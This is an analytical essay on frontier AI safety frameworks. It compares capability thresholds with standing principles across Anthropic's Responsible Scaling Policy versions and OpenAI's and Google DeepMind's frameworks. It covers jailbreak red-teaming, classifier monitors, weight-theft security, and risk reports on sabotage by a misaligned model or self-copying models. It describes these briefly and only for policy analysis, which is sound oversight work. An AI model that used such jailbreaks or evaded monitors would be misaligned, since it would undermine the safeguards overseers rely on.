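# Capability thresholds and standing principles in frontier AI safety plans

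## What a safety framework promises and what its duties are tied to

A frontier AI safety framework is a document that sets out how a company will test its frontier models for the ability to cause a catastrophe, what protections it will put in place, and when it will hold a model back. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI calls its a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its a Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more joined them later.

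METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had a safety framework by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also gives a total of twelve, but for companies that published or updated a framework during 2025.

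Most of these documents cover the same three dangers: a model that helps people make biological weapons, a model that mounts or assists cyberattacks, and a model that automates AI research and so speeds up progress in everything else. Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation and misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its developers did not intend. Meta covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. Cohere concentrates on more everyday harms, such as malware and unlawful discrimination. METR found conditions for halting development in only eight of the twelve frameworks, and capability thresholds in nine.

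### The parts of a commitment

Every commitment in these documents has six parts, though its drafters may not have specified all of them. A trigger brings the commitment into force, and a duty sets out what the company must then do. The company has to produce evidence that it has done its duty, and somebody has to judge that evidence. There should be a consequence if the company fails. The sixth part is a procedure for amending the commitment, which is easy to overlook but often determines how much the other five are worth.

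A capability threshold is a type of trigger that brings a duty into force when a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability. One kind of duty is a fixed end-state, where the company specifies in advance the level of protection that a future threshold will require, such as security against state attackers. A company that ties a specified safeguard to a threshold has made an if-then commitment. If a model has capability X, the company will have safeguards Y in place, or wait until they are ready.

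Unlike a capability threshold, a standing principle applies at all times and states the company's duty as an aim, such as making a strong argument that catastrophic harm will not become much more likely. The company has to work out what that aim requires in a given month.

Anthropic has rewritten its framework more often and more openly than most developers, and its documents contain an example of each type, plus one that fits none.

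| | ASL-3 safeguards (RSP 2.2) | Security against states (RSP 2.2) | "Strong argument" (RSP 3.4) | Red-teaming goal (Roadmap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Model may give serious weapons help to people with basic training | AI progress runs at double its past pace | A capability level that current models already exceed | A date, 1 January 2027 |
| Duty | Meet set criteria for deployment and security | Stop weight theft by states; details to follow | Argue strongly that catastrophe will not become significantly more likely | Match outside bounty hunters at finding jailbreaks |
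| Evidence | Capability Report and Safeguards Report | Capability Report; none yet specified for the safeguards | Risk Report every three to six months | One comparative report |
| Judge | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two | The same two; board and trust must also approve in some cases | Anthropic |
| Consequence of failure | Interim measures, then withdrawal, deletion or a training pause | No training or deployment, under the policy's general promise | Disclosure; delay only in certain competitive situations | Public admission |
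| Amendment | Board approval after consulting the trust | The same | The same | Company revises the goal and logs the change |

The ASL-3 clause comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force from May 2025 to February 2026. ASL stands for AI Safety Level, Anthropic's name for a set of safeguards matched to a level of capability. The trigger was a model's ability to "significantly help" people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic compared that help with what the same people could do with the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year. The burden of proof probably mattered more than the wording, because Anthropic would treat a model as having crossed the threshold unless testing showed that it was far enough below it.

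The duty required Anthropic to make the deployed model robust against persistent attempts at misuse and to protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy and run) against most attackers, though not against states that specifically target the company. Even this duty left much to judgement. Expert testers had to show that attackers were "highly unlikely" to extract dangerous help consistently, but Anthropic didn't specify a number of testing hours or a pass mark.

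If the required safeguards were not in place, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. Without such measures, Anthropic would withdraw the model or, if the gap was in security, delete its weights. It would also pause training of any equally capable model until the security standard was in place. Under a footnote to the amendment procedure, Anthropic might lower the required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones.

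The same document set a fixed end-state for security at a threshold called AI R&D-5, where Anthropic would need, at minimum, to be able to stop state-level adversaries from stealing model weights. The company estimated that "effective compute", a measure combining raw computing power with gains in efficiency, had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024: 4.2-fold from more computing power, 2.8-fold from better algorithms and 3-fold from improvements after initial training. It set the threshold at two years of such progress in one year, or roughly a thousandfold increase (35 × 35). It did not specify the safeguards in comparable detail, but promised to describe them before it trained or deployed a model that reached the threshold.

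The "strong argument" clause is the closest thing to a standing principle in Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Under it, a developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using the model or stealing it. The clause is not purely a standing principle, because Anthropic pairs it with a capability threshold very close to the old ASL-3 trigger, now limited to chemical and biological weapons. But Anthropic describes its most powerful models as already having that capability, so in practice the duty always applies. The clause is listed among recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic expects to meet this one continuously but does not guarantee that it will.

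The evidence goes into periodic Risk Reports. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) addresses the risk of sabotage by a misaligned model with an argument based on eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that expected harm from known misalignment is low. It then lists limitations. Critics can at least challenge an argument in this form claim by claim.

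In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, objected that Anthropic promises a good argument and then decides for itself what counts as one. That is accurate, but the same two executives also made the final decision under version 2.2. They now have more latitude, because requiring a "strong" argument is a less specific standard than version 2.2's described ability and set of criteria.

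Outside review limits this a little. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR could publish that disagreement but had no power to overturn the decision.

The last column shows a duty tied to a date. Anthropic keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals on which it grades itself. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined, with a deadline of 1 January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of finished and altered goals, the company met this goal on 6 October 2026. It had built an automated system and run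 it on eight bounty questions against three generations of its biological-weapons filters. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 pairings and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

That test is more precise than any in the other three columns, but it belongs to the weakest kind of commitment. Anthropic calls Roadmap goals "not hard commitments" and can change them. In May 2026, ten days before a security project was due, it postponed the deadline by four and a half months and published its reasons.

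### How firmly a duty binds

The red-teaming goal was precise but barely binding, which suggests that precision and binding force are separate properties. A commitment's trigger and duty specify when the company must act and what it must do, but how firmly the commitment holds depends on who judges compliance, the consequences of failure, and how easily the company can rewrite it.

Thresholds can be quite soft in this sense. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026 and repeatedly changed the thresholds. In 2024 it demoted one of them, for models able to copy themselves and survive on their own, to a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing. According to its policy page, Anthropic reworded the threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 after readers pointed out that the text was ambiguous. It reworded that threshold again in July.

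Principles, for their part, can have the force of law. Courts have long enforced a duty to take reasonable care without a list of what care involves. California's Senate Bill 53 obliges large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, and that obligation covers an open-ended promise in the framework as much as a numerical one. (Anthropic handles the statute in a separate compliance document, so the law does not simply convert every line of its RSP into a legal duty.)

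The distinction matters most for understanding how Anthropic's policy changed in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research centre GovAI, describes the original policy as a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. For future capability levels, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced required safeguards with arguments that a developer should be able to make. It also separated what Anthropic would do regardless of other companies from what it recommended to the industry but could not promise to do alone.

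Anthropic had a different reason for each change. It replaced fixed lists of controls because, it writes, they had proved "overly rigid". It retreated from unilateral promises because it worried that a careful developer that paused alone might hand the lead to careless ones. It could have made either change without the other, by keeping an unconditional promise to pause but tying it to the quality of an argument, or by keeping its lists but making them conditional on what rivals did. Because it made both changes on the same day, nobody can attribute what followed solely to the move from thresholds towards principles.

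An earlier revision offers a somewhat cleaner comparison because it loosened the specification without weakening the commitment. In October 2024, with version 2.0, Anthropic replaced tests specified in advance with a case that each model was far enough from the thresholds, and it replaced detailed ASL-3 controls with outcomes to achieve. It kept its promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Seven months later, Anthropic put ASL-3 protections into effect, so a loosely specified duty still led to burdensome action. This is a single case, and the company was judging its own compliance, but it counts against the idea that flexible wording must make a commitment meaningless.

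Most real plans are mixtures. OpenAI's framework has capability thresholds, but the duty they trigger, to "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk, is an aim. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required an open-ended argument about misalignment once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. The current version also has thresholds. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a securities filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had met its threshold for automated AI research, based on what it expects from future models. Under version 3.4, that finding makes outside review compulsory for any heavily redacted Risk Report on such models. It also triggers the promises about delay if the competitive conditions hold, but does not by itself oblige the company to stop.

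It is therefore more useful to compare how frameworks fill in these parts, and four questions help with that. First, can anyone tell that a model has crossed a threshold? This matters most for if-then commitments, which may never take effect if nobody can tell when their conditions are met, though a company working from a principle still has to know roughly what its models can do. Second, how well does each design work when a danger arises that its drafters didn't list? Third, how easily can a company follow the wording of its commitment while missing the purpose? Fourth, how much of the commitment remains after a few years of amendments, once keeping it has begun to require sacrifices?

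## The case for capability thresholds

In 2023 experts disagreed about whether AI models would be able to cause a catastrophe within a few years, within decades or ever, and serious protections were too expensive for a company to adopt on a guess. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published under the organisation's earlier name, ARC Evals, proposed a way to act without settling the disagreement. A developer would state which dangerous capabilities its current protections could handle. If a model exceeded that limit, the developer would stop building more capable ones until its protections were strong enough.

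Holden Karnofsky set out the case for capability thresholds, with a detailed example, in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). He had worked on the idea with METR, and he credits the term "if-then commitments" to another paper. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, makes the developers' own case in its brief *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called its threshold-based plan "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and it acknowledged the influence of METR's proposal in its new Frontier Governance Framework.

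### From threat model to decision

A company setting a threshold starts with a threat model, which is an account of who might cause a catastrophe, how they would do it and what currently stops them. Karnofsky's example is a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. He argues that somebody with the right experience could make certain weapons on a fairly modest budget, but that few people have the experience and even fewer want to use it that way. A model that gave expert advice to anyone who asked would remove the first obstacle. But if governments tightly controlled materials such as synthetic DNA, good advice might not be enough to build a weapon.

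OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses five tests to decide which dangers should have a threshold. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, impossible to achieve with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or irreversible. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI dropped political persuasion from the framework on these grounds. It also moved nuclear weapons to a list of topics for further research, partly because studying them fully requires access to classified information. Some dangers therefore have no threshold because they are hard to measure, even if they are serious.

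The next step is to write the threshold. Karnofsky imagines an attacker with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. A model crosses the threshold if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The companies mostly avoided such numbers. The table compares OpenAI's April 2025 thresholds with those in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy.

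| | Lower threshold | What it triggers | Higher threshold | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: biological and chemical | "High": gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats | High-standard security; misuse safeguards before outside release | "Critical": lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
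| OpenAI: cybersecurity | "High": automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of software flaws | As above, plus safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use | "Critical": finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or plans and executes new kinds of attack | The same halt |
| OpenAI: self-improvement | "High": worth a strong mid-career engineering assistant for every researcher | High-standard security | "Critical": a superhuman research agent, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time needed in 2024, for several months | The same halt |
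| Anthropic: weapons | CBRN-3: significantly helps people with basic technical training | ASL-3 deployment and security | CBRN-4: raises a team of new biology PhDs to roughly the level of a world-class state programme | ASL-4 expected; details to follow |
| Anthropic: AI research | AI R&D-4: can "fully automate" an entry-level remote researcher's work | ASL-3 security and an argument about misalignment | AI R&D-5: two years of AI progress in one | At least ASL-4 security |

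Both companies measure how much their models help with weapons against a fixed baseline year, 2021 for OpenAI and 2023 for Anthropic. The fixed year matters because a company that compared each model only with the previous one could find each increase small even as the total grew large.

Google DeepMind's framework, one of the three best-known early ones, calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In 2024, the company defined them as levels "at which models may pose severe risks" and listed possible security and deployment measures. According to Karnofsky, it had not yet specified which measures each level would require. It left that choice to case-by-case judgment and said it intended to match measures to levels later.

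The company then has to find out how close its models are to the threshold, ideally before they reach it. The most informative experiment would give novices the model, basic equipment and instructions to build and release a weapon, and compare them with a control group. Nobody can run that experiment, so Karnofsky describes several substitutes. Researchers could have volunteers do the hardest laboratory steps with a harmless pathogen. They could also have a human expert play the part of a future model over Slack, see where the advice makes a difference, and turn the transcripts into automated tests. Most of the tests in use when he wrote were simpler, such as questions about biology and chemistry.

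The simple tests work because they are easier than the task that matters. A model that can't answer the questions is very unlikely to be able to coach somebody through making a weapon. But a model that answers them all may still be a poor coach, so passing doesn't establish that a model is dangerous, and results become ambiguous as models improve. Karnofsky proposes a buffer, so that the company acts when tests suggest the threshold is near.

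Anthropic built a buffer into its testing schedule. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy required full testing once a model had four times the effective compute of the last fully tested model, or once six months of improvements in fine-tuning and prompting had accumulated. Anthropic tested versions without safety training, because a model that refuses a task can still be capable of it, and had to allow for the tools and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use. It also had to forecast how much results might improve before the next round of testing. OpenAI begins with automated tests that have preset warning scores, followed where necessary by slower "deep dives" such as laboratory studies. It treats any single result as a lower bound on what people may later get the model to do.

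If a model has crossed the threshold, or might have, the developer needs to protect it from misuse and theft. Theft matters because anyone holding the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. Under METR's proposal, a developer that couldn't prevent misuse would not deploy the model, even internally. If it couldn't prevent theft, it would secure the weights as well as possible and build no more models with that capability until its security was good enough.

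The last step is to decide whether to proceed or wait. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the process. The threat of delay gives the earlier steps their force. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic described its promise to pause or delay as "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its own policy.

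### Why tie a duty to a capability?

People can agree to an if-then commitment while disagreeing about almost everything else. METR addressed its proposal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it was too early to worry. Both groups might accept it because they don't have to agree on how likely a dangerous capability is. Suppose that safeguards cost $1 billion, and that a model with some capability would cause $20 billion of expected harm without them. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that the capability will arrive expects $10 billion of harm and would buy the safeguards today, while someone who thinks the chance is 1% expects $200 million of harm and would not. But both can agree to buy the safeguards if the capability arrives, because its probability would no longer matter and they would both be comparing $20 billion of expected harm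 with a $1 billion cost.

They still have to agree on the $20 billion and trust the test. METR stated this second condition as "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate!" Karnofsky concedes that developers will probably never be able to rule out a dangerous capability completely, so anyone who thinks the danger is huge and imminent may find every such commitment too lax. He notes that some people at the other extreme doubt that weighing costs and benefits in advance is ever useful. The compromise appeals mainly to people between these positions, who were probably a large group in 2023.

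A related argument is that capability thresholds limit costs. Under an if-then commitment, developers of harmless models pay for little beyond testing, and a company whose fears prove exaggerated can continue development. Anthropic called this approach "proportional". The same argument supports lighter requirements for smaller companies, and METR offered much simpler policies to developers that weren't pushing the frontier.

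Thresholds should also make it easier for outsiders to check whether a company keeps its commitments. They can compare a published threshold with the published test results and the safeguards in place, instead of having to judge the whole of an open-ended safety argument. The Frontier Model Forum argues that without thresholds, safety decisions may become "more ad hoc".

The Forum prefers capability thresholds to limits on computing power or on risk, partly for this reason. Regulators can easily measure the computing power used to train a model, but developers keep finding ways to get more ability from less computing, so it is a poor guide to danger. A limit on risk itself, such as a maximum probability of mass deaths, would be the most direct. Aviation regulators can set such limits, for example on the chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, because they have data on past failures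 and understand how aircraft fail. Nobody has comparable data for frontier AI. Capability is more closely tied to harm than computing power is, and it is easier to measure than risk.

In practice, outsiders have been able to check only part of this. Anthropic kept its detailed list of worrying weapons capabilities confidential and planned to share it only with bodies such as government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum. It promised a roughly annual outside review of whether it had followed its procedures, but the reviewer would not assess whether its conclusions were right. OpenAI bases its final judgement on a threshold on the "totality of available evidence", not only test scores. Outsiders can therefore verify fairly well that a company acted after declaring a threshold crossed, but they will find it much harder to verify that the company was right to declare one uncrossed.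 A company has a motive to declare a threshold uncrossed if crossing it would trigger an expensive duty.

METR and Karnofsky saw company frameworks as practice for regulation, in which developers would find out which tests and protections worked before they became compulsory. Neither expected voluntary promises to be enough. Karnofsky imagined formal standards and outside audits starting one to two years after his paper, with regulation to follow once the practices had matured. He also warned that if-then commitments are much better suited to dangers that a company can prevent at a single point than to harms that build up through many small incidents.

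The last argument is that thresholds help a company prepare before any model is dangerous. METR wanted developers to "move from broad caution-oriented principles to specific commitments" so that they would know which protections to build first. Karnofsky adds that a company can set a schedule by combining the commitment with a forecast of its models' progress. He quotes Anthropic as saying that its security and safety teams "had to greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of being ready for ASL-3 in time. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy estimated that 5–10% of employees would need to work on security or something close to it. A missed deadline would also delay a product, so people who don't work on safety have a reason to care whether the safeguards are finished.

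This benefit somewhat weakens the claim that costs arise only if the capability does. Strong security takes a long time to build, so a company that waits for the threshold before starting won't have it ready in time. It has to hire people and write software based on a forecast, and it won't get that money back if the forecast is wrong. In the earlier example, the person who sees a 1% chance has to pay part of the $1 billion in advance. An if-then commitment can still postpone the burden of operating the safeguards, including blocked requests, slower research and delayed releases.

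### The ASL-3 activation

The main evidence that a threshold can lead a company to do expensive work is Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. No earlier Anthropic model had needed more than ASL-2, which was meant to stop opportunistic attackers and ordinary misuse.

*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic began preparing the protections before it had Claude Opus 4. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was sufficiently far below the weapons threshold but had improved on some related biology tasks, so Anthropic decided to protect its next top model whether or not it could show that the protections were required. Opus 4 then did clearly better on those tasks, and some outside testers reported that it behaved differently in kind from any model they had tested. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold,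 but never claimed that it had, and reserved the right to remove the protections if further testing showed that they were unnecessary.

Anthropic's smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, improved less than Claude Opus 4 and remained under ASL-2. As the threshold's supporters had predicted, the stricter safeguards applied only to the more dangerous model.

ASL-3 had seven criteria for deployment, from mapping the threats to fixing breaches quickly. Anthropic's biosecurity advisers said that making biological weapons takes a long time and repeated help, so the company concentrated on universal jailbreaks, especially those that extract accurate, detailed answers to most questions in a subject. A jailbreak that obtains a single fact is much less useful to an attacker, and the ASL-3 measures weren't designed to stop it.

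The main defence was a set of separate AI models, called Constitutional Classifiers, that monitored users' messages and Claude's replies and blocked dangerous material as it appeared. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples, generated from descriptions of three kinds of request: forbidden, clearly acceptable, and acceptable but close to forbidden. At launch the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also included chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

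Slower, more accurate systems looked for attacks that the classifiers had missed. Anthropic paid outsiders to find universal jailbreaks and hired firms to watch black markets for them. When somebody found one, a model would generate many variations, and Anthropic would retrain the classifiers to recognise the whole family, aiming to do so within days or weeks. It also exempted some vetted organisations from certain blocks, because legitimate biologists sometimes need answers that resemble dangerous ones.

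On security, Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* describes more than 100 controls. For example, two people had to authorise access to the weights, and employees' computers could run only approved software. A less common measure limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. Because a large model's weights take up so much storage, such a limit makes stealing them slow. If the weights filled one terabyte and an attacker could send out only one megabyte a second, the theft would take more than eleven days, giving the security team time to notice. Anthropic wrote that installing these limits had been a "forcing function" for understanding how data moved out of its systems, and that this had improved its ability to detect attacks.

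Anthropic says it acted early because it wanted the protections ready before they became compulsory and expected to need time to improve them. Both reasons depend on an approaching requirement, which suggests that the policy prompted some of this work, and the hiring that Karnofsky reports fits that explanation. But we can't tell how much the policy contributed, because a company with Anthropic's interest in safety might have built similar defences without a threshold. The evidence that the defences worked also came mostly from Anthropic, which reported that testers had found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks and that it had ways to fix them.

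Anthropic also made the security target easier less than a month before it had to meet it. The old standard had required protection against all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a hostile state. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May, also excepted all other insiders compromised by a state, and any insiders who had or could request access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic argued that the weapons threat behind ASL-3 didn't justify protection against those people. That may be correct, but Anthropic had committed itself to a fixed standard and then changed it.

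Even so, this is good evidence for the argument about deadlines. Within about 20 months of announcing its policy, Anthropic had protections that slowed its systems, used computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate users, and it applied them to a model that it wasn't sure needed them. That summer it took a smaller step of the same kind, writing a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4, which METR reviewed, to practise for a research threshold that the model had not reached (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic's present, more principle-based policy depends on periodic Risk Reports that take much the same form, so the threshold policy appears to have helped produce them.

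### Safeguards that nobody can yet build

The ASL-3 requirements were difficult but possible to meet. When Anthropic set them, it said it believed they were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". Higher thresholds are a harder test of the design, because a company may have to promise something that nobody knows how to do.

Security against governments is the clearest example. RAND, an American research organisation, published *Securing AI Model Weights* in 2024, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind used its guidance in their frameworks. RAND defined five security levels by the attackers that each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professionals looking for easy targets, and level 3 criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 should stop routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies. Level 5 should stop top-priority operations by the most capable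 of those agencies, and RAND called it "currently not possible". Anthropic's fixed end-state for AI R&D-5, protection against theft by states, falls somewhere in the top two levels, and Anthropic suspected that it might need even stronger security than it had specified.

Strictly speaking, a company can always keep its commitment by waiting, even if the safeguard it promised is impossible to build. But the commitment then becomes very demanding, because the delay turns into a halt of unknown length. METR accepted this from the start. It wrote that adequate protection might depend on major scientific advances for a model that could cause human extinction, or one that could automate AI research and quickly lead to such a model, and that a policy might commit a developer to an "indefinite pause" until those advances came.

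Supporters of fixed end-states also reply that a requirement can be correct even if no company can meet it. If a model would be safe to hold only behind defences that could stop a determined government, a company that says so tells the public how much protection the model needs, and tells governments that private companies may need their help. If the company instead lists only the protections it can achieve, readers may mistake the best available protection for enough protection.

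I think this reply is right about the information if the requirement is correct. But companies write these requirements years in advance, and Karnofsky warned that many of the tests and safeguards of 2024 "could look ill-conceived after just another year or two". He thought some would age better than others, such as strong security for weights, because it is needed against so many different dangers. A fixed end-state for security is therefore easier to defend than one that names particular filters or testing methods.

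OpenAI avoided the problem of prediction by not specifying its highest safeguards in advance. If a model reaches a Critical threshold, its 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate. This default is strict and doesn't depend on guesses about future technology, but a company may end up writing the requirement when the model is already finished and competitors are close behind. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model got that far. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* on 18 August that the company was rewriting the framework after its Astra model had neared the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published two weeks later, concluded that the model had crossed it.

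The reply about true information also supports only something weaker than an if-then commitment, because a company can publish what safety requires without promising to wait for it. Anthropic has done roughly this since February 2026 in its recommendations for the whole industry. Governments can still act on the recommendations, but Anthropic's security team no longer has to meet them before the next model can go ahead, and that deadline had made ASL-3 effective.

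## The case for standing principles

Holden Karnofsky, who made much of the case for capability thresholds in 2024, joined Anthropic in January 2025 and began pushing to rewrite its policy a month later. He led the work on version 3.0, in which Anthropic dropped its promise to delay models until the required safeguards were ready. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal essay published the same day as version 3.0, he wrote that he was excited about the change, not resigned to it, and that the old policy had begun to do harm.

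His aims have changed less than his method. He still wants safety frameworks to do what he wanted in 2023, which is to push companies into building protections, give regulators tested practices to copy, and spread a common understanding of the dangers. (A voluntary pause in AI development was never one of his main aims, although many readers thought it was.) But he no longer thinks a company should work out what would make a future model safe and then bind itself to provide it.

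### When a promise compels the wrong action

Karnofsky calls a rigid commitment a double-edged sword because it will make it harder for a company to do the wrong thing later if its drafters predicted the future well, but harder to do the right thing if they predicted badly. In the latter case, employees who care about safety will spend their time complying with a requirement that no longer matters much, and colleagues burdened by it may turn against safety work in general.

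This argument depends partly on how much harm the company would cause without a commitment. Suppose a well-chosen commitment would prevent 10 units of that harm, and a badly chosen one would waste effort that could have prevented 6. If p is the chance that the commitment is well chosen, it is worth making when 10p > 6(1 − p), or when p is above 37.5%. Somebody who distrusts the company will expect it to cause more harm when left free. Replacing the 10 with 30 lowers the threshold to about 17%. Karnofsky and his critics could therefore agree about how hard it is to predict AI and still disagree about binding promises, because they disagree about what the company would do without them.

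His evidence comes from inside Anthropic. He believes the old policy made the company's models harder to jailbreak for weapons-related requests. That work took more than building classifiers to block such requests. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into production systems and keep them cheap to run, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and partner companies that offer Claude on their own platforms had to run the same classifiers. The people involved reported to different managers and disagreed about what was dangerous, but the policy gave them one stated goal.

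Even so, Karnofsky is unsure that the goal deserved so much effort. A commenter on his essay, who admitted to having thought about the question for only about five hours, doubted that the effort had achieved much. The commenter estimated that people could jailbreak basically any model with about ten hours' work, which would hardly delay a serious weapons project.

The results in security were more mixed. The ASL-3 standard led Anthropic to focus on a few measures to protect model weights, especially limits on outgoing data. Karnofsky worries that the company neglected many small, dull improvements that would have protected against more kinds of attack. Employees also disagreed about whether the standard required Anthropic to stop technically sophisticated insiders with authorised access to the weights. Karnofsky considers that requirement unrealistic in the time available, but he believes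 that Anthropic probably met the standard even without the data limits if it excluded such insiders.

The higher safety levels worked worst. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to be ready for state attackers by then, except by pausing, possibly for years, or by putting security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be similar. Work on these levels lacked the urgency of the ASL-3 work. Staff could try long shots that would probably waste resources, or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirement wouldn't arrive soon. The prospect of such a severe penalty also put pressure on the company when it judged its own models.

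He concludes that the best goals are ambitious, achievable and "robustly beneficial", meaning they remain worth pursuing compared with other uses of the same effort. He compares the company to a runner who runs five kilometres faster when trying for a personal record than when trying for a world record.

This is a good argument about motivation, but a company might reach every achievable goal and still build a model it can't control, because those goals may not be enough for safety. Karnofsky accepts this, and doesn't think either version of the policy could keep risk low on a voluntary basis. Under the old policy, Anthropic was supposed to stop if its protections fell short of what safety required, while under the new one it is supposed to say so in public.

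Karnofsky also doubts that the threat of a pause was the main reason for progress on ASL-3. He thinks people made progress because everyone at the company knew that its leaders had publicly declared the goal. He expects embarrassment, annoyed executives and poor performance reviews to remain strong incentives. Nobody can test this on ASL-3, because the threat of delay was also present. The Roadmap is a better test, since missing a goal doesn't delay a model. So far, Anthropic has met its red-teaming goal early but postponed a security project.

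### What follows from crossing each threshold

The new policy still contains capability thresholds. Anthropic built version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, around a three-column table. The left column lists four thresholds, the middle column gives the company's own plans for each, and the right column describes what Anthropic thinks every developer would have to show for the whole industry to keep catastrophic risk low. A condensed version of the table follows.

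| Threshold | What Anthropic plans to do on its own | What it recommends that every developer argue |
|---|---|---|
| Known kinds of chemical or biological weapon: the model significantly helps people with basic technical training | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | Individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| New kinds of chemical or biological weapon: the model can replace a world-leading specialist on a well-funded team | Extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses; advise policymakers on early detection and response | The same for well-resourced attackers, probably with security near RAND's level 4 |
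| Sabotage: people rely heavily on AI systems that could plausibly undermine safety irreversibly | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the overall risk | The systems won't carry out such sabotage |
| Automated research: AI can replace the company's researchers or dramatically speeds up AI progress | Complete ambitious security projects; log and analyse all critical development work; test the models' alignment; publish findings with outside review | No user, thief or insider will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, and the models are unlikely to cause one themselves |

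Crossing either of the two weapons thresholds triggers a binding minimum level of protection. Anthropic can change the details of its ASL-3 protections but has promised to keep them at least as robust as they were. At the sabotage threshold, its firm duty is to publish an assessment. At the automated-research threshold, which Anthropic said in November that it had met, it must carry out a programme of work, but no item in that programme guarantees a particular level of safety.

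The promises therefore become weaker as the danger grows. Anthropic expects, but doesn't guarantee, that it will continuously meet its own recommendations for basic weapons help and sabotage. For automated research, it broadly expects only to lead the industry in practices that reduce risk. In Version 2.2, by contrast, the requirements became stricter at each higher threshold. Anthropic may now be more candid about what it can deliver, but it offers the fewest assurances about protecting the public from the most dangerous models.

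Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases, both of which depend on competitors. The promises apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those past the automated-research threshold. In the first case, Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay as needed until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make strong arguments of this kind. It will then delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

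The actual situation will probably lie between these two. Several companies may be close together while at least one is careless, or no company may know enough about the others to say. Anthropic has not promised to delay in that case, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell which case it is in. It also promises a "significant effort" to match any competitor's better safeguard that it could adopt at similar cost, but this does not necessarily include a delay while it does so.

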